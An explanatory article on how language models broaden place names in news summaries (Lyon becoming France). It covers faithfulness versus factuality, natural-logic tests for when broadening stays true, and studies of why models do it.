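# Entity generalisation in news summaries written by language models: when a specific place becomes a broader region

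## What it means for a summary to broaden a place name

Entity generalisation means replacing a named person, organisation or place with a broader term. People do this when they condense a text, and so do language models when they summarise the news. With places, the broader term is usually a larger region. For example, a newspaper might print "A gas leak in Lyon forced 300 people from their homes on Tuesday", and a summary might repeat the sentence with "France" in place of "Lyon".

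The second sentence, with "France" in place of "Lyon", is still true because Lyon is in France. But a reader with a sister in Lyon no longer knows whether to call her, and a reader in Lille may worry for nothing. Anyone who wants to follow the story no longer has the city's name to search for. Readers also can't tell from the summary that a more exact place was available. The same change can make other sentences false. If Lyon had banned diesel cars, it would be false to say "France has banned diesel cars".

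### How a language model writes a summary

Language models write abstractive summaries, which *Text Summarization of Czech News Articles Using Named Entities* (2021) defines as summaries made up of sentences that were not in the original. Extractive programs instead score the sentences of the article and copy out the ones with the highest scores.

The new sentences come into being one small piece at a time. The software splits the article, together with the instruction to summarise it, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the summary and repeats the computation on the longer text. If x stands for the article and the instruction, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary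 is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This formula allows the next token to be a word that does not occur in the article. After "A gas leak in", "Lyon" is a strong candidate because the article contains it. "France" and "a" also have some probability, and "a" might lead to "a French city". All three can continue into a grammatical sentence.

The probabilities depend on the article and on what the model learned in training from a very large amount of other text. Lyon and France often appear together in that text, so a model can write "France" in its summary of an article that doesn't contain the word.

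An extractive program copies sentences from the article, so it cannot replace a place name with a broader one of its own. It can still lose the place if it copies a sentence about "the city" but not the earlier sentence that names it. Both extractive programs and language models can also pick up a broader name that the journalist used, because reporters vary their wording and an article about Lyon may well have "France" in its headline. A region in a summary therefore doesn't prove that the model generalised, and finding out where the word came from requires comparing the summary with the whole article.

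### Faithful and factual

Researchers judge whether the statements in a summary are faithful, meaning that the source article supports them, and factual, meaning that they are true whether or not the article supports them. Statements that meet one standard usually meet the other, but statements that name places can easily meet only one.

*Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022) includes a news article about a fire at a firm called Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington, a village in eastern England. The human-written summary correctly puts the fire in Cambridgeshire, the county that contains Wimblington, but the county's name does not appear in the article. The summary is therefore factual but, by a strict reading, unfaithful to the article. The summarisation system that Dong and colleagues tested put the fire in Oxfordshire, a different county, which is neither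 factual nor faithful.

A summary can also be faithful but not factual, if the article itself is wrong. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries made by three web browsers with the source articles. One article gave the title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease specialist, as "He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not", which is only the name of a chapter. The browser's summary gave the correct title, so the annotator marked it as contradicting the source. If the summary had repeated the article's mistake, it would have been faithful but not factual.

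Whether an article supports a broader place name depends on how much geography the reader is assumed to know. Hardly anyone would object if a summary of an article about Lyon added "in France". Wimblington is a harder case, since most people outside the area could not name its county. The published studies tend to be strict. Dong and colleagues class "Cambridgeshire" as unfaithful, although Wimblington is in that county. Xia and colleagues list as unverifiable a summary that correctly called the Sensex and the Nifty "Indian" stock indices, because the article did not mention the country. A study that counts every unsupported name will count the harmless Cambridgeshire and the wrong Oxfordshire alike, so its total is a poor measure of how often readers end up with a wrong location.

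The terminology has also changed. In their April 2022 preprint, Dong and colleagues wrote of summaries faithful to the document and those faithful to "world knowledge"; the version published that December mostly uses "factual" for the second. Older papers may therefore use "faithful" for what is called factual here.

### Five things that can happen to a place name

A named entity is a word or phrase that picks out one particular person, organisation, place or similar thing: "Lyon" is a named entity and "the city" is not. When a summariser reaches a place name in an article, five outcomes are possible. For the gas leak in Lyon they look like this:

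- **Keep:** "A gas leak in Lyon forced 300 people from their homes."
- **Omit:** "A gas leak forced 300 people from their homes."
- **Broaden:** "A gas leak in France forced 300 people from their homes."
- **Narrow:** "A gas leak in the Croix-Rousse district of Lyon forced 300 people from their homes."
- **Swap:** "A gas leak in Marseille forced 300 people from their homes."

Only broadening is entity generalisation. The others matter because they are easily confused with it and a fix for one may not help with another.

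Chat assistants have broadened, narrowed and swapped places in their answers. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union compiled from tests by public broadcasters in 18 countries, includes examples of all three from ChatGPT. When asked whether to worry about bird flu, ChatGPT broadened a place by stating that there had been only seven cases "in the UK and Europe", which was false because seven was the figure for the UK alone. In reply to the same question, it narrowed a place by writing that regions "like Shropshire and parts of Dorset" had set up prevention zones against the disease, which was also false because the zone covered the whole of England, Scotland and Wales. It swapped places in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, where it wrote about the Persian Gulf instead. These were answers to questions and not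 summaries of a single article, so they establish only that models make such changes to places in news text.

Omission and broadening are closely related. *Named Entity Inclusion in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) mentions them together, as the tendency of summarisers to replace named entities with vague synonyms or leave them out. But omission is easier for a reader to notice. "A gas leak forced 300 people from their homes" is obviously missing a location, while "A gas leak in France" seems to include one, so the reader is less likely to ask where the leak happened.

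A summary can also add a place without removing one. "Lyon, France" keeps the city and adds the country, and the "Indian" in front of Sensex and Nifty also adds a country. Xia and colleagues found a less obvious addition in a summary of a report on a fire in San Mateo County, California. The summary placed the burnt housing project in Redwood City, a name that appears only in the title of a video on the same page, not in the article's text. Such additions may need checking, but they don't take any detail away from the reader.

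Broadening a place name is not always a fault. Dong and colleagues point out that, in the Wimblington case, naming the county helps readers who do not know UK geography understand where the village is. "Cambridgeshire" is arguably more useful to a national audience than "Wimblington", but "Wimblington, Cambridgeshire" would have served all readers with one more word.

### A country is not a kind of city

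The textbook example of generalisation is replacing "poodle" with "dog". Linguists call "dog" a hypernym of "poodle" because it names the wider class that includes poodles. Much of the early work on generalising summaries relied on this relation. *Source-summary Entity Aggregation in Abstractive Summarization* (González, Louis and Cheung, 2022) describes a 2019 study in which Kouris and colleagues trained a summariser on documents where they had replaced single nouns with hypernyms.

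Lyon is a part of France, whereas a poodle is a kind of dog. If a poodle bit the postman, then a dog bit the postman, because the poodle is a dog. But if Lyon elected a new mayor, France did not, because France has its own elections, laws and population. What is true of a part may not be true of the whole, but an event that happened in the part also happened in the whole. This is why the statement about the gas leak stays true when "Lyon" becomes "France" and the one about the diesel ban does not.

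Places also have hypernyms. Lyon is a city, a French city and a European city. *TESA* (Jumel, Louis and Cheung, 2020), a dataset of general phrases that stand in for lists of names, gives the example of London and Paris, which a writer may later call "two European cities". This phrase names the kind of thing they are, as "dog" does for a poodle. Naming the kind is safer than naming the larger region that contains the place. If Lyon has banned diesel cars, "a French city has banned diesel cars" is vague but still true.

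When a summary moves from part to whole, it replaces a place with a region that contains it. Any place has several such regions, one inside another. The *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), a test of how well language models keep to limits on the detail they disclose about a person, records locations as a path from city to state or province, country and continent. The further a summary moves along this path, the less useful it is to the reader, even if it stays accurate, as it would if it placed the Lyon gas leak in "Europe".

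Many regions in the news do not fit on such a path. The benchmark treats two of them as special cases. "Bay Area" includes cities besides San Francisco, so the benchmark counts it only as evidence of California. "Pacific Northwest" covers parts of both the United States and Canada, so it identifies no country, and the next level that safely contains it is North America. "The Middle East" is defined even more loosely, with no single agreed list of members.

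A writer can easily choose a region of this sort that does not contain the place. People make this mistake too. González and colleagues quote a human-written summary that gives Prince Harry a "Caribbean tour". In the article, he travels from the Bahamas to Jamaica, which both fit the phrase, and then to Brazil, which is in South America.

### Where readers meet these summaries

Some summaries appear on the news site itself. Reuters Institute's *How Norway's public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences* describes how NRK puts a box of bullet points under the headline of many articles. A service from OpenAI generates the points, and NRK's journalists review them before publication. This gives someone who knows the story a chance to restore a specific place name, such as "Lyon", if the summary has broadened it. In one week of May 2024, the boxes appeared on 89 articles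 and readers opened them 359,000 times.

Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet can each summarise whatever page is open, and no editor checks the result. Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 of these summaries in February and March 2026, from 13,777 political articles by 15 American news outlets. Summaries in the sample they read by hand were about ten sentences long, which in principle leaves plenty of room to name a city.

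Phone notifications leave very little of a news story. Apple's iPhones can condense the alerts that news apps send, and have sometimes done so wrongly. The Apple news site 9to5Mac recounts one case in which a summary under the BBC's name falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of a health-insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple switched the feature off for news apps in January 2025 and brought it back later that year with a warning in red, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reproduces: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines." The warning was still there in August 2026, according to Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*. By then Apple was in talks with publishers about delivering breaking news through Siri.

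Chat assistants also summarise news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of survey respondents worldwide used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 34% had it summarise the news, and this was the most common use in Canada and the UK. Google, Bing and the South Korean portal Naver also show AI-written summaries in their search results, though Google doesn't show them for some queries about breaking news.

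An assistant's answer may draw on several articles, so it can be unclear which one a place name should match. Readers do not always check the original articles, either. Across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents in the same survey used chatbots for news, but only 4% of all respondents said that they always or often click through to the original source, so more than half of the chatbot users do so less often.

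### A term from summarisation research

The idea of generalising an entity comes from research on summarisation that was mostly not concerned with misplaced events. Jumel and colleagues regarded generalisation as a skill that summarisers lacked. They complained that the field called any rewording "abstractive" and had paid little attention to abstraction proper, the move from particular instances to a general concept. González and colleagues shared this interest and looked for entities that are "generalized in the summary". They call the result aggregation because they studied sets of names that one phrase replaces, as when Superman, Wonder Woman and Archie become three comic book characters. Few of their cases involve places, and the most common of those are plural nouns such as "other countries", which don't name a region.

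Work on errors in AI-written news, by contrast, records many wrong places but has no separate category for them. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* puts its three bird flu and Gulf mistakes in three different categories: Shropshire and Dorset under fabricated facts, "the UK and Europe" under inaccurate scope or generalization, and the Persian Gulf under incorrect representation of entities. The scope category is the closest to place-name broadening, and its definition includes a geographic example, a UK law presented as an EU one. But it also covers an answer that turned the lack of any Czech law on surrogacy into a ban, which isn't a geographic error. Xia and colleagues sort errors by how they arose, for instance through wrong attribution or imprecise wording, so a city that turned into a country could fall under more than one of their labels. Anyone who wants to count only place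 errors has to re-sort the individual examples.

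## Testing whether the broader place name is still true

A true generalisation is a broader place name that leaves the summary's statement true, though less informative. A false generalisation makes the statement false or leaves it without support in the source article. Four questions usually tell them apart:

1. Does the new region contain the place?
2. Does the name only give the location of an event or a thing? It could instead name whoever acted, the area where a rule applies or the area that a figure describes.
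3. Does the sentence contain "all", "no", "only", "first", an exact number or a superlative such as "largest"?
4. Does the source article support the broader statement anyway?

Checking in this order saves work. The check can stop if the region contains the place, the name only gives a location, and the sentence has none of these words, because the broader statement is then usually true whenever the original is. Otherwise, the broader statement may not follow from the original, and someone has to look for support in the rest of the article. For example, an article about school closures in Lyon may also report later that the whole country closed its schools.

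### An article about Lyon

Suppose that a newspaper prints this invented report:

> A water main burst in Lyon on Monday night, after the wettest November in Lyon since 1950. Every school in Lyon closed on Tuesday, though schools in neighbouring Villeurbanne stayed open. Nobody was hurt in Lyon, according to the city's fire service. The mayor of Lyon spoke to residents at the town hall.

A model then summarises the report and writes "France" each time in place of "Lyon".

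"A water main burst in France" is still true because "France" only gives the location of the burst, and the sentence contains no "all", "no" or superlative.

The summary "Every school in France closed" is false because schools in Villeurbanne, which is also in France, stayed open. If the report had left out Villeurbanne, it would have neither contradicted nor supported the summary.

"Nobody was hurt in France" may be true, but the report doesn't support it. The fire service was speaking about Lyon, and the same rain could have injured someone in Grenoble.

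"The mayor of France spoke to residents" is false because France has no mayor, but a model is unlikely to write anything so odd. It could more easily write "The French government spoke to residents", which sounds natural but is also false if the speaker was a local mayor.

"The wettest November in France since 1950" is unsupported. Lyon can have a record month while Brittany stays dry.

Four of the five sentences fail even though Lyon is in France. A checker who only looked at a map would pass them all.

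### Upward and downward entailment

One statement entails another if the first cannot be true without the second also being true. "A water main burst in Lyon" entails "A water main burst in France", but "Every school in Lyon closed" does not entail "Every school in France closed". Natural logic explains the difference. *A Brief History of Natural Logic* (van Benthem, 2008) describes it as the idea that people can draw many conclusions directly from the form of ordinary sentences, without translating them into symbols. The idea goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. Its modern version is the monotonicity calculus, a set of rules for replacing a word with a broader or narrower one. Van Benthem proposed the method in 1986 and Sánchez Valencia worked it out in 1991, according to *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014).

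MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, illustrate the calculus with sentences about animals. "Some parrots talk" entails "some birds talk", so the sentence stays true when a broader word replaces the narrower one. This is called upward entailment. "No" produces downward entailment, where only replacing a broader word with a narrower one is guaranteed to keep the sentence true. "No fish talk" entails "no carp talk", but not the other way round. With "most", neither replacement is guaranteed to keep the sentence true. "Most humans talk" does not entail "most animals talk", or vice versa.

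Places fit the same pattern once they appear in a phrase such as "in Lyon". Let In(r) stand for everything in region r. Because Lyon is part of France, everything in Lyon is also in France:

In(Lyon) ⊆ In(France)

"A water main burst in Lyon" implies that a water main burst in France, because everything in Lyon is also in France. "Every school in Lyon closed" doesn't imply that every school in France closed, because France has thousands of other schools, any of which could have stayed open. Similarly, "Nobody was hurt in Lyon" doesn't imply that nobody was hurt in France, because people could have been hurt elsewhere in the country.

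Icard and Moss list how the common English quantifiers, words such as "every" and "most", behave in this respect. For schools in Lyon, their list gives the following results:

| Sentence about Lyon | Does it entail the same sentence about France? | What could be different elsewhere in France |
|---|---|---|
| Some schools in Lyon closed | Yes | |
| At least three schools in Lyon closed | Yes | |
| Not every school in Lyon closed | Yes | |
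| Every school in Lyon closed | No | Some schools stayed open |
| No school in Lyon closed | No | Some schools closed |
| At most three schools in Lyon closed | No | Many more closed |
| Exactly three schools in Lyon closed | No | Others closed as well |
| Most schools in Lyon closed | No | Nearly all stayed open |
| Few schools in Lyon closed | No | Nearly all closed |

The position of the place name matters as well as the quantifier. Van Benthem points out that "all" is downward in the noun that follows it and upward in the rest of the sentence. Changing "Lyon" to "France" can therefore make "All the schools in Lyon closed" false, but "All the ministers travelled to Lyon" stays true, because anyone who travelled to Lyon travelled to France. A checker who rejected every sentence with "all" would reject some that are true.

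### Words that reverse the direction

Several expressions besides "no" turn an upward sentence into a downward one. MacCartney and Manning, who built an entailment checker on this logic, also list "not", "without" and "refuse to". "The army refused to send engineers to Lyon" does not imply "The army refused to send engineers to France", because the army may still have sent some to Lille. MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, adds the condition after "if". "If it snows in Lyon, the airport will close" does not imply that the airport will close whenever it snows somewhere in France. In MacCartney and Manning's model, verbs of opinion such as "think" block the inference altogether. Tourists who think that driving in Lyon is dangerous may not think the same about driving in France.

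Two reversals cancel each other out. MacCartney and Manning note that "nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "nobody can enter without a passport", because "without" reverses the direction and "nobody" reverses it back. "Only" can have the same effect. "Schools closed only in Lyon" means that schools closed in Lyon and nowhere else. Everywhere outside France is also outside Lyon, so "schools closed only in France" is true as well, although it would give most readers a very wrong idea. But if the report mentions "the only burns unit in Lyon", the summary cannot call it "the only burns unit in France", because "only" here counts the burns units within one place rather than limiting the places where something happened.

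Numbers are harder because news reports seldom state whether a figure is complete. A claim about "at least three" people stays true when the place becomes broader, and a claim about "at most three" stays true when it becomes narrower. "Exactly three" combines the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* explains, so it may become false in either direction. MacCartney observes that a bare "three" could mean either "at least three" or "exactly three". Suppose a storm kills three people in Lyon and two in Grenoble. "The storm killed three people in France" is true if "three" means "at least three", but readers normally take a death toll as a full count, which for France is five.

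Superlatives and "first" depend on a comparison, and a broader place name changes what is compared. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2014) include the example that "our first black President" does not entail "our first president". Similarly, the first tram line in Lyon need not be the first in France. Van Benthem calls "best" highly dependent on context and notes that a best friend need not be a best acquaintance. The wettest November has a further problem because it is ranked by comparing Lyon's rainfall across years, and a national ranking would need different measurements for every year.

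Some sentences fail the test without containing a warning word such as "all" or "most". "Unemployment in Lyon fell" does not entail that unemployment in France fell, because the rate describes the whole area named. The same is true of average rents, turnout and air quality. "Diesel cars are illegal in Lyon" has an unstated "all" in front of "diesel cars". Headlines are especially ambiguous because they often drop the quantifier. "Lyon schools close" may mean that some did or that they all did, and the reader has to check the body of the article to know whether "French schools close" is a fair replacement. This is why the test starts with the area a rule or figure covers and looks at particular words afterwards.

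MacCartney remarks that most entailment software of the time did not penalise a conclusion for leaving out detail, which works because most contexts are upward, but fails with negation, certain quantifiers and restrictive verbs. A person reading a summary quickly probably takes the same shortcut, because replacing "Lyon" with "France" looks as if it only removes detail, as it does in many sentences.

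### Why "in Lyon" passes up and "Lyon decided" does not

If Lyon's council raises bus fares, a newspaper may write that "Lyon decided to raise bus fares". Here "Lyon" means the council rather than the geographical area. Lyon is in France, but the council does not make decisions for the country, so "France decided to raise bus fares" would be false.

MacCartney discusses the same contrast with Kyoto and Japan. If "Kyoto" entailed "Japan" in the way that "poodle" entails "dog", then "Kyoto is a beautiful city" would entail "Japan is a beautiful city", which is nonsense. MacCartney therefore treats the two names as referring to different things, like the names of two people, and lets only "in Kyoto" entail "in Japan". Icard and Moss add that verbs can also allow this inference from a part to the whole. For example, someone who lives in Lyon lives in France.

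Place names in the news often do something other than give a location. Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier (2018), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation*, sorted 2,720 place names from 200 news articles. They called a name literal if it refers to a place where something happens or is located, and associative if it refers to something connected with the place, as in "Toronto Police". About 53% were literal and 47% associative. The literal group included names with a mixed or ambiguous meaning, which made up 10% of the total, so fewer than half of the names only gave a location. The study covered articles rather than summaries, and its associative group also includes languages and nationalities, but the figures suggest that anyone checking a summary will often have to decide what role a place name plays.

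An associative place name can sometimes be replaced with a broader one and still be true. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* includes the instructions for a location-finding model, which has to mark "Spanish" in "Spanish ham" and "US" in "US Supreme Court" as non-literal. Spanish ham is still European ham, because it is one of many hams from Europe. The US Supreme Court is not the North American Supreme Court, because "US" is part of the name of one particular court. "The mayor of Lyon" can't be broadened either, because it refers to the holder of one office.

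The instructions in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) allow only two answers, literal or not, but some names are hard to classify. Zhang (2015) reports in *Exploring Metaphorical Senses and Word Representations for Identifying Metonyms* that the official annotators of a standard dataset disagreed about 15% of the time on whether a place name was literal. *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* (2020) includes a sentence about an office that coordinates "aid from Malaysia to Kosovo", where "Malaysia" could mean the country or its government. "Aid from Southeast Asia" is true if it means the country, but wrongly suggests a joint effort by several states if it means the government. In doubtful cases, it is safer to assume that the name refers to an actor and keep it.

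Capitals are an exception, since journalists also use their names for national governments. "Paris recalled its ambassador" can become "France recalled its ambassador" because both names refer to the same government. The same change would make "Paris raised parking charges" false, because there "Paris" means the city council.

"A French city" avoids both kinds of failure, as it did with the diesel ban, because whatever is true of Lyon is true of at least one French city:

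P(Lyon) and FrenchCity(Lyon), therefore there is an x such that FrenchCity(x) and P(x)

A true statement about a named French city almost always stays true when "a French city" replaces the name, whether the city "decided to raise bus fares" or "closed every school". But "No school in a French city closed" sounds like a claim about all French cities, so the summary would have to read "In one French city, no school closed".

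### When the region does not contain the place

González and colleagues quote the phrase "Caribbean tour" from a summary, but the phrase is geographically wrong because Prince Harry's last stop was Brazil. An attentive reader can catch the mistake because Brazil appears later in the summary, but a shorter summary might include only "Caribbean tour". A region that replaces several places has to contain all of them. "The Americas" would do so here, and "the Caribbean and Brazil" would be more exact.

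González and colleagues also print a summary in which the musician Jack White will play "five states". The summary is faithful, because the article uses that phrase. But the article's guess at the five includes Puerto Rico, which is a US territory, not a state, so if the guess was right, the summary is not factual.

Many places share a name, so a summary can also name the wrong region. Gritta and colleagues use the headline "Springfield robber escapes from Waldo County Jail", in which Springfield is a town in Maine. A summary that placed the story in Illinois, whose capital is also called Springfield, would be wrong. Membership of a political union needs to be checked separately from the continent. Zurich is in Europe but not in the European Union, and London has been outside the Union since 2020, so "an EU city" is wrong for both.

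When a region has vague edges, whether a place lies inside it does not always have a yes or no answer. Cairo is in the Middle East by almost any definition and Lisbon by none, but Kabul is in it by some definitions and not others. A broader name is safe only if the place falls inside it on every common definition. If the definitions disagree, a checker should record the case as uncertain, and an editor can avoid the problem by keeping the original name. Istanbul is a slightly different case because it lies partly in Europe and partly in Asia, so "an explosion in Europe" may be true or false depending on the district.

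The borders of a disputed territory may be clear even though governments disagree about who owns it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and most governments still regard it as part of Ukraine. If an article reports an explosion in Sevastopol, the largest city in Crimea, a summary that places it "in Russia" or "in Ukraine" adds a claim about ownership that the article may have avoided. The same problem arises with Srinagar, which is in the part of Kashmir that India controls and Pakistan claims. A gazetteer that lists one country for each place hides the dispute. A summary stays faithful if it uses the article's own description or a name that both sides accept, such as "Crimea".

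### Is a true generalisation a fault?

"A water main burst in France" passes the test, but people can still disagree about whether it belongs in a summary. One argument for including it is that summaries are meant to leave out detail, so a shorter statement is acceptable if it is still true. This view fits the research that treats generalisation as a skill, though González and colleagues left open when a general phrase is better than a specific one.

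The opposing view is that location is one of the basic facts of a news story, and that a vague place name can mislead even when it is accurate. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how a true remark can mislead. Listeners expect a speaker to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, which Grice called the first maxim of quantity, and they draw conclusions when the speaker is not. In Grice's example, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener naturally concludes that the speaker does not know the town.

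A reader of "A water main burst in France" could likewise conclude that nobody has reported which city it was, or that the city doesn't matter because the effects are national. Both conclusions are false, but nothing in the summary shows this. Grice warns that a speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is liable to mislead. He also observes that when a speaker is less specific than they could have been, listeners tend to assume the speaker lacked the information, so "a French city" has a milder form of the same problem.

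Grice's framework also gives some support for using the broader name, since under a second maxim speakers should not give more information than the exchange requires. Grice was unsure that this maxim was needed. Readers also know that a summary is short, so they may attribute a missing detail to lack of space and infer nothing more from it. Grice argued from invented conversations and did not measure what readers of news infer, so his account shows how "France" could mislead but not how often it does.

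However, brevity is a weak reason to generalise when one name replaces another. "France", for example, is two letters longer than "Lyon". Generalisation only saves space when one phrase replaces several place names, such as "three French cities" for "Lyon, Grenoble and Saint-Étienne".

Which of the two views fits better also depends on the reader. Someone who lives in Lyon needs to know whether the burst main affects their tap water and whether to take the children to school. "France" is too broad to help them, even though the sentence is true. A reader in Melbourne with no connection to France may lose nothing. If the main had burst in a French village as little known as Wimblington, the country's name would even be more useful to this reader than the village's.

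But the reader in Melbourne may have a flight booked to Lyon, or one to Paris that they now worry about for no reason. They are also less able than a French reader to guess that a burst main is a local problem. The broader name is therefore defensible only for readers who would do nothing differently if they knew the city, and a publisher cannot tell in advance who they are. For a general audience, it makes sense to treat replacing "Lyon" with "France" as a fault, though a less serious one than a false statement, and to accept a broader name where it groups several places that the summary has no room to list.

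## Why language models replace a place with a larger region

Five causes might explain why a model writes "France" even though the article contains "Lyon": a tight word limit, a tendency to use common names, habits learned from summaries in the training data, background knowledge that overrides the article, and caution about being wrong. Several may affect the same sentence. Most of the evidence for them comes from question answering, science summaries or geography tests, and hardly any concerns broadened place names in news summaries.

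### A tight word limit

A word limit can explain only some broadened names. Replacing a list of places with a region saves space, but replacing "Lyon" with "France" does not. If a news app allows twelve words for a summary of floods in Lyon, Grenoble, Saint-Étienne and Valence, the list of towns takes five words and "southeastern France" takes two. An instruction to be brief makes short wordings more likely, so the model may well choose the region.

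Models can turn a list of places into a region when someone asks them to. *ClimateSOM* (2025) describes a tool for exploring climate simulations in which a language model condenses lists of California counties into descriptions of regions. Most raters found the descriptions reasonable, but the model had more difficulty when the counties were scattered. Models summarising news probably have the same difficulty with places such as Lyon, Lille and Bordeaux, which, unlike Lyon and Grenoble, share no obvious region smaller than France. But the tool's designers wanted regions, so their test doesn't show that a model would choose one just to save space.

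There is some evidence that a length limit changes the wording of a summary. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025), researchers asked Meta's LLaMA 3 for summaries of between 25 and 200 words and found that the average word length varied with the length of the summary. They did not look at place names.

*Not too long do read* (2025) counted named entities in very short summaries of scientific papers. Most of the models used fewer for the length of their text than human writers did. But nearly all the models exceeded the length the researchers wanted, so a lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason. A low count also can't show whether the models replaced the missing names with broader terms or left them out.

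### The pull of common names

"France" appears far more often in ordinary text than "Villeurbanne". To see how this could affect a summary, let x stand for the article and w for the words of the summary so far, such as "A water main burst in". Bayes' theorem splits the odds between the two names into two factors:

P(France | x, w) / P(Villeurbanne | x, w) = [P(France | w) / P(Villeurbanne | w)] × [P(x | France, w) / P(x | Villeurbanne, w)]

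The first factor is how much more common "France" is after these words in general, and the second is how well the article fits "France" compared with "Villeurbanne". Suppose "France" is 200 times more common. If the article fits "Villeurbanne" 10,000 times better, "Villeurbanne" is still 50 times more likely to appear in the summary. If the article fits it only 100 times better, perhaps because it names the town once and the country in every other paragraph, "France" is twice as likely. These numbers are invented, and a model computes the odds without separating the two factors, but the formula explains why a little-known place would need stronger support from the article than a famous one.

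Models identify countries more accurately than cities. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) gave 14 models the coordinates of cities and asked them to name the city at each point. Depending on the model, 59–97% of answers had the right country, 26–73% had the right province or state, and only 1–23% had the right city. A neighbouring city counted as wrong. Among the answers with the wrong city, 80% still had the right country. Familiarity also seems to matter, because the models named the right city more often in North America (14.7%) than in South Asia (2.6%).

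Language models may know even less about areas within a city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and compared their descriptions with those in Airbnb listings. Without further training, two models did worse than randomly picked descriptions, and the third did only slightly better.

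Both experiments tested what models can recall from coordinates alone, whereas a summariser gets the town's name from the article. When a model in GPSBench missed the city, it often named a more prominent city in the same country rather than a larger region. The results therefore make it plausible that a model that broadens a town to a country will usually pick the right country, but they don't show that weak knowledge of a town makes a model drop its name.

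One older program did replace a place with its country because of how it handled names. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg, 2019) describes a system that turns database entries into sentences. The system wrote each name in full the first time, then used a language model called BERT to choose a pronoun or a single word from the name for later mentions. BERT could fill only one token, and its vocabulary had no single token for "Punjab", so "Punjab, Pakistan" became "Pakistan". "New York" became "York" for a similar reason.

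Current models don't have this limit because they can write a name as several tokens. A name that needs several isn't necessarily at a disadvantage, either. If a model divides "Villeurbanne" into "Ville", "urb" and "anne", the probability of the whole name is:

P(Ville) × P(urb | Ville) × P(anne | Ville, urb)

If the article contains the name, the last two factors will usually be close to 1 once the model has written "Ville", so the whole name is almost as likely as its first piece.

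### Habits learned from other summaries

Developers often train summarisers on articles paired with human-written summaries. If journalists wrote many of those summaries for distant readers, a model could learn that "France" is a normal way to refer to Lyon. It might then write "France" in a summary for people who live in Lyon.

In the Wimblington fire example that Dong and colleagues describe, the article names a village and the human-written summary names its county. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to include a county in its summaries, even when the article doesn't mention one. The system that put the fire in Oxfordshire may have learned this, although a single example can't establish the cause.

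Models don't pick up every habit of the people whose summaries they learn from. Ulčar and Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *Sequence to sequence pretraining for a less-resourced Slovenian language*, trained several models on Slovene news articles and their summaries. The human writers commonly rounded numbers and heavily reworded the text, but the models did not round numbers and frequently copied whole sentences. Rounding a number, like broadening a place name, gives up precision to make a text simpler, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that models simply inherit such habits. However, these models were small by current standards, and larger ones may imitate style more closely.

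Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), instructions to raters of chatbots and question-answering systems have often told them to favour specific answers. Such ratings would encourage a model to keep "Lyon". Raters of news summaries may not receive similar instructions, and the instructions could differ between developers.

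### Background knowledge that overrides the article

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, tested what happens when an article contradicts what a model learned in training. They replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones and asked eight models to summarise the results. If a text called Confucius a US philosopher and the summary called him Chinese, without mentioning the US, they counted this as a harmful factuality error because the summary was true but unfaithful to the text.

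They altered the names in two ways. In the "soft" method, a program converted each name into a list of numbers representing its meaning, added random noise and looked up the nearest word. In the "hard" method, GPT-4o chose a plausible wrong name of the same type, so that a place became another place of similar scale.

The table gives the results for summaries by GPT-4o. The last column is calculated from the published figures and excludes names for which neither the true nor the altered form appeared in the summary.

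| Altered names | True name restored, of all altered names | True name restored, of names that appeared in either form |
|---|---|---|
| Soft method, whole text | 5.35% | 32% |
| Soft method, first quarter of the text | 11.81% | 41% |
| Soft method, middle half | 2.35% | 31% |
| Soft method, last quarter | 0.97% | 21% |
| Soft method, names central to the topic | 20.51% | 43% |
| Hard method, whole text | 2.11% | 10% |

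Restoration looks rare in the middle column because summaries leave out most names. When a softly altered name did appear in either its true or altered form, GPT-4o wrote only the true form about a third of the time. The last column also shows a smaller difference between the beginning and the end of a text, because summaries contain few names from the end. The restoration rate was much lower with the hard method, perhaps because its wrong names were more believable.

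Larger models generally restored more names. With the soft method, the rate was 5.35% for GPT-4o and 2.81% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved their rates, which suggests that they were already able to follow the text more closely than they did.

These results show that background knowledge can displace a name in a summary, but the texts came from Wikipedia and the study did not measure broadening. If a text wrongly said "Marseille" and the summary said "France", Li and colleagues would have counted an omission, because the summary contained neither the true city nor the false one. They also counted names that the model left out completely as omissions. For GPT-4o, about 83% of the softly altered names were counted as omissions, and the published totals don't show how many of these became broader terms.

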